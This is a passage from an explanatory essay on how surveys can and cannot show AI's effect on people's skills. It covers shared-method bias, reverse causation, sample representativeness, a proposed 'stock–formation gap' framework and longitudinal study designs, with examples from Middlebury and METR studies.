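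*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports a similar result from a science task. Students rated their ability to use AI and to monitor their own thinking, but these ratings did not predict how carefully they used AI or how well they did.

### Two answers from one questionnaire

If people who report more reliance on AI also report more harm from it, part of the correlation may come from the questionnaire itself. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and someone in a gloomy mood may rate everything badly. This *shared-method bias* can arise whenever the same person provides both measures by answering the same kind of question.

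Suppose that true reliance and true harm are unrelated, but a quarter of the variation in people's answers about each comes from how readily they agree with statements. Their answers about reliance and harm will then have a correlation of 0.25, which many researchers would report as a finding. Reversing some of the statements helps, but it is safer to measure either reliance or harm without self-reports, such as by using chat logs for reliance or a test for harm.

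The bias can also make AI look good. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), a separate survey of 634 Middlebury students, found that AI use was more common among students who believed it improved their learning. These students may have tried AI because they expected it to help, come to believe in it after it did help, or wanted to justify an existing habit.

*Reverse causation* is a related problem, in which low skill leads to AI use instead of the other way round. In the same survey, 87.1% of students with below-median grades used AI, compared with 80.3% of those with higher grades. If weaker students averaged 50 on a test, stronger students averaged 70, and AI affected nobody's score, these rates of use would still leave AI users about 2.5 points behind non-users, because a larger share of users would be weaker students. The gap would be larger if weaker students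 were also much more likely to be heavy users.

The survey asked for first-year college grades, which can be used to check the direction of causation. Most fourth-year students had finished their first year before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have lowered their grades from that year. If those among them with low first-year grades now use AI more, AI did not cause the difference in those grades.

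### Whether the change lasts

Even if AI did reduce effort for the workers Lee and colleagues surveyed, that would show only how they worked while using it. As Trattner points out, such self-reports describe people's experiences and do not demonstrate a loss of skill. A cook who uses a food processor chops fewer onions by hand but may still be quick with a knife.

Asking people how well they could work without AI is not much better, since those who rely on it most have had the fewest recent chances to find out. Some skills may also decline more than others. Trattner cites a study by Casner and colleagues, which found that the flying skills pilots rarely practised in automated cockpits had declined, especially mental ones such as navigation and remembering procedures. A pilot asked about her "flying skills" in general might think only of the ones she had kept.

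### What surveys do establish

Surveys are still useful because beliefs, motives and feelings matter in themselves and tests don't measure them. In a survey at Middlebury, 68.5% of respondents thought AI improved their understanding of course material, but only 37.6% thought it improved their grades. These figures are good evidence of how common the beliefs were among respondents, whether or not the beliefs were true. Students may still exaggerate to please the researchers, but their answers aren't being used here as a substitute for test scores.

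Surveys can also show who holds a belief and who acts on it, provided the respondents are representative. Contractor and Reyes emailed every student at the college, and 27% started the survey. They weighted the answers so that the mix of subjects matched the college's records. Their estimate that 82.5% of students used AI was close to the 85.2% found by a student newspaper's survey, which suggests that the results did not depend much on who chose to respond. Students could still have hidden their use from both surveys.

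By contrast, METR recruited its technical workers partly through its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so we can't infer from its figures what technical workers in general believe.

Surveys are often the only way to learn why people use AI as they do. Some Middlebury students said they used it as a tutor when no teacher was available, and some said they had it do their work to save time in busy weeks. Test scores would not have revealed these reasons, which a college could address by adding teaching hours for the first group and spreading out deadlines for the second.

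Students' explanations can also be more balanced than their answers to rating questions. In their experiment, Contractor and Reyes asked students to explain in their own words how AI affects learning. Of those who named at least one effect, 69% named both a benefit and a harm. Of all the answers the researchers could code, 40% mentioned AI as an explainer or tutor, 43% mentioned shortcuts, and 55% said the effect depended on how people use it. A question that asked only whether AI helps or harms learning would have missed these mixed views.

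For some outcomes, such as enjoyment, a person's own answer is the best measure available. Students with access to AI rated their enjoyment of the session about 0.6 points out of 10 higher than those without it, although chance could explain the difference (p = 0.063). If the difference is real, it matters for willingness to learn, because people are more likely to return to something they enjoy.

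Researchers can also use surveys to test knowledge directly, by comparing answers with the facts instead of relying on how well-informed respondents feel. In the Middlebury survey, about 19% of students misunderstood the rules on AI, and only 10% knew about the premium AI tools the college provided.

### The stock–formation gap

Fan proposed the term *stock–formation gap* in 2026 for a blind spot in the data on AI and skill. The gap is the difference between what current data can show about people using skills they already have (the "stock") and what the data can show about people acquiring new ones ("formation"). It is not a score that one could calculate for a school or a country. One person can be doing both, like an experienced programmer who uses existing skills while learning an unfamiliar library.

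AI companies' records contain millions of conversations, mostly from skilled workers, but don't show whether anyone became better at the task. Experiments measure that, but the largest Fan reviewed had about 1,000 participants. In about 47% of the 574,740 student conversations that one company report classified, students simply asked for a result and took it, but we don't know how those students would have done on a test.

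Fan separates the quantities that a better study would have to record:

- *Z*, the kind of help the researchers assign, such as answers, hints or feedback
- *A*, the share of the mental work the person actually does
- *Y*, the quality of the work produced with AI
- *K₀* and *K₁*, the person's ability without AI before and after a period of use

The change in skill is K₁ − K₀. Suppose a student's unassisted score goes from 50 to 54 over a term while her AI-assisted essays go from 60 to 85. Company records would show at most the 25-point improvement in *Y*, but her skill rose by only 4 points. The effect of AI on her skill is the difference between that gain and the gain she would have made without AI. If similar students who worked without AI improved by 10 points, AI reduced her learning by about 6 points but did not make her less skilled than before.

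*Z* and *A* can differ because people don't always use a tool as its designers intended. One student can click through hints until the answer appears, while another can take a full solution and check every line. Randomly assigning the tool therefore shows the effect of offering it, but not whether that effect came from how much thinking students did.

Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to tests taken without AI. Fan also proposes randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the person's own attempt. Researchers on specialised tutoring platforms already link records to learning in this way, but Fan found no comparable system for the general chatbots that most students use.

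### Following the same people over time

Such a study could include surveys. Researchers would follow the same people for a year or more and, every few months, test them briefly without AI, ask about their AI use and confidence, and collect their chat logs. If people's scores began to fall only after their use increased, reverse causation would be less likely. The logs would also replace people's recollections of when they started using AI, which weakened the study of Chinese pupils. But researchers would still need random assignment to rule out other causes, such as a new phone.

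Frequent testing could distort the results, because tests are a form of retrieval practice and might preserve a skill that would otherwise have faded. Testing some randomly chosen people only at the start and end would show whether this had happened. Trattner adds that a later difference too small to distinguish from chance doesn't prove that AI did no harm. Researchers should decide in advance how large a loss would matter and recruit enough people to rule out a loss of that size.

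Few people would give up AI for a year, so keeping them in the study would be difficult, as METR's second trial showed. The Middlebury experiment offered $5 for one session and $50 for both, and 97% of students came back, but it asked them to work without AI for only about an hour.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. The pilot randomly assigned people to one of two models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

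This measures assisted performance and doesn't compare AI with no AI. But a study of skill could also give everyone a chatbot, randomly vary the kind of help, as Fan proposes, and ask people to work alone only for the tests.

METR also wants to survey its technical workers again and compare the gains they forecast with the gains they later report. That would show whether their answers are consistent, but not whether they are right, because both are self-reports. Researchers could use tests to find out how well people's sense of losing a skill predicts an actual decline. If it predicted decline well in writing but poorly in mathematics, for example, a large, cheap survey could provide useful warnings about writing, but schools would still have to test mathematics directly.
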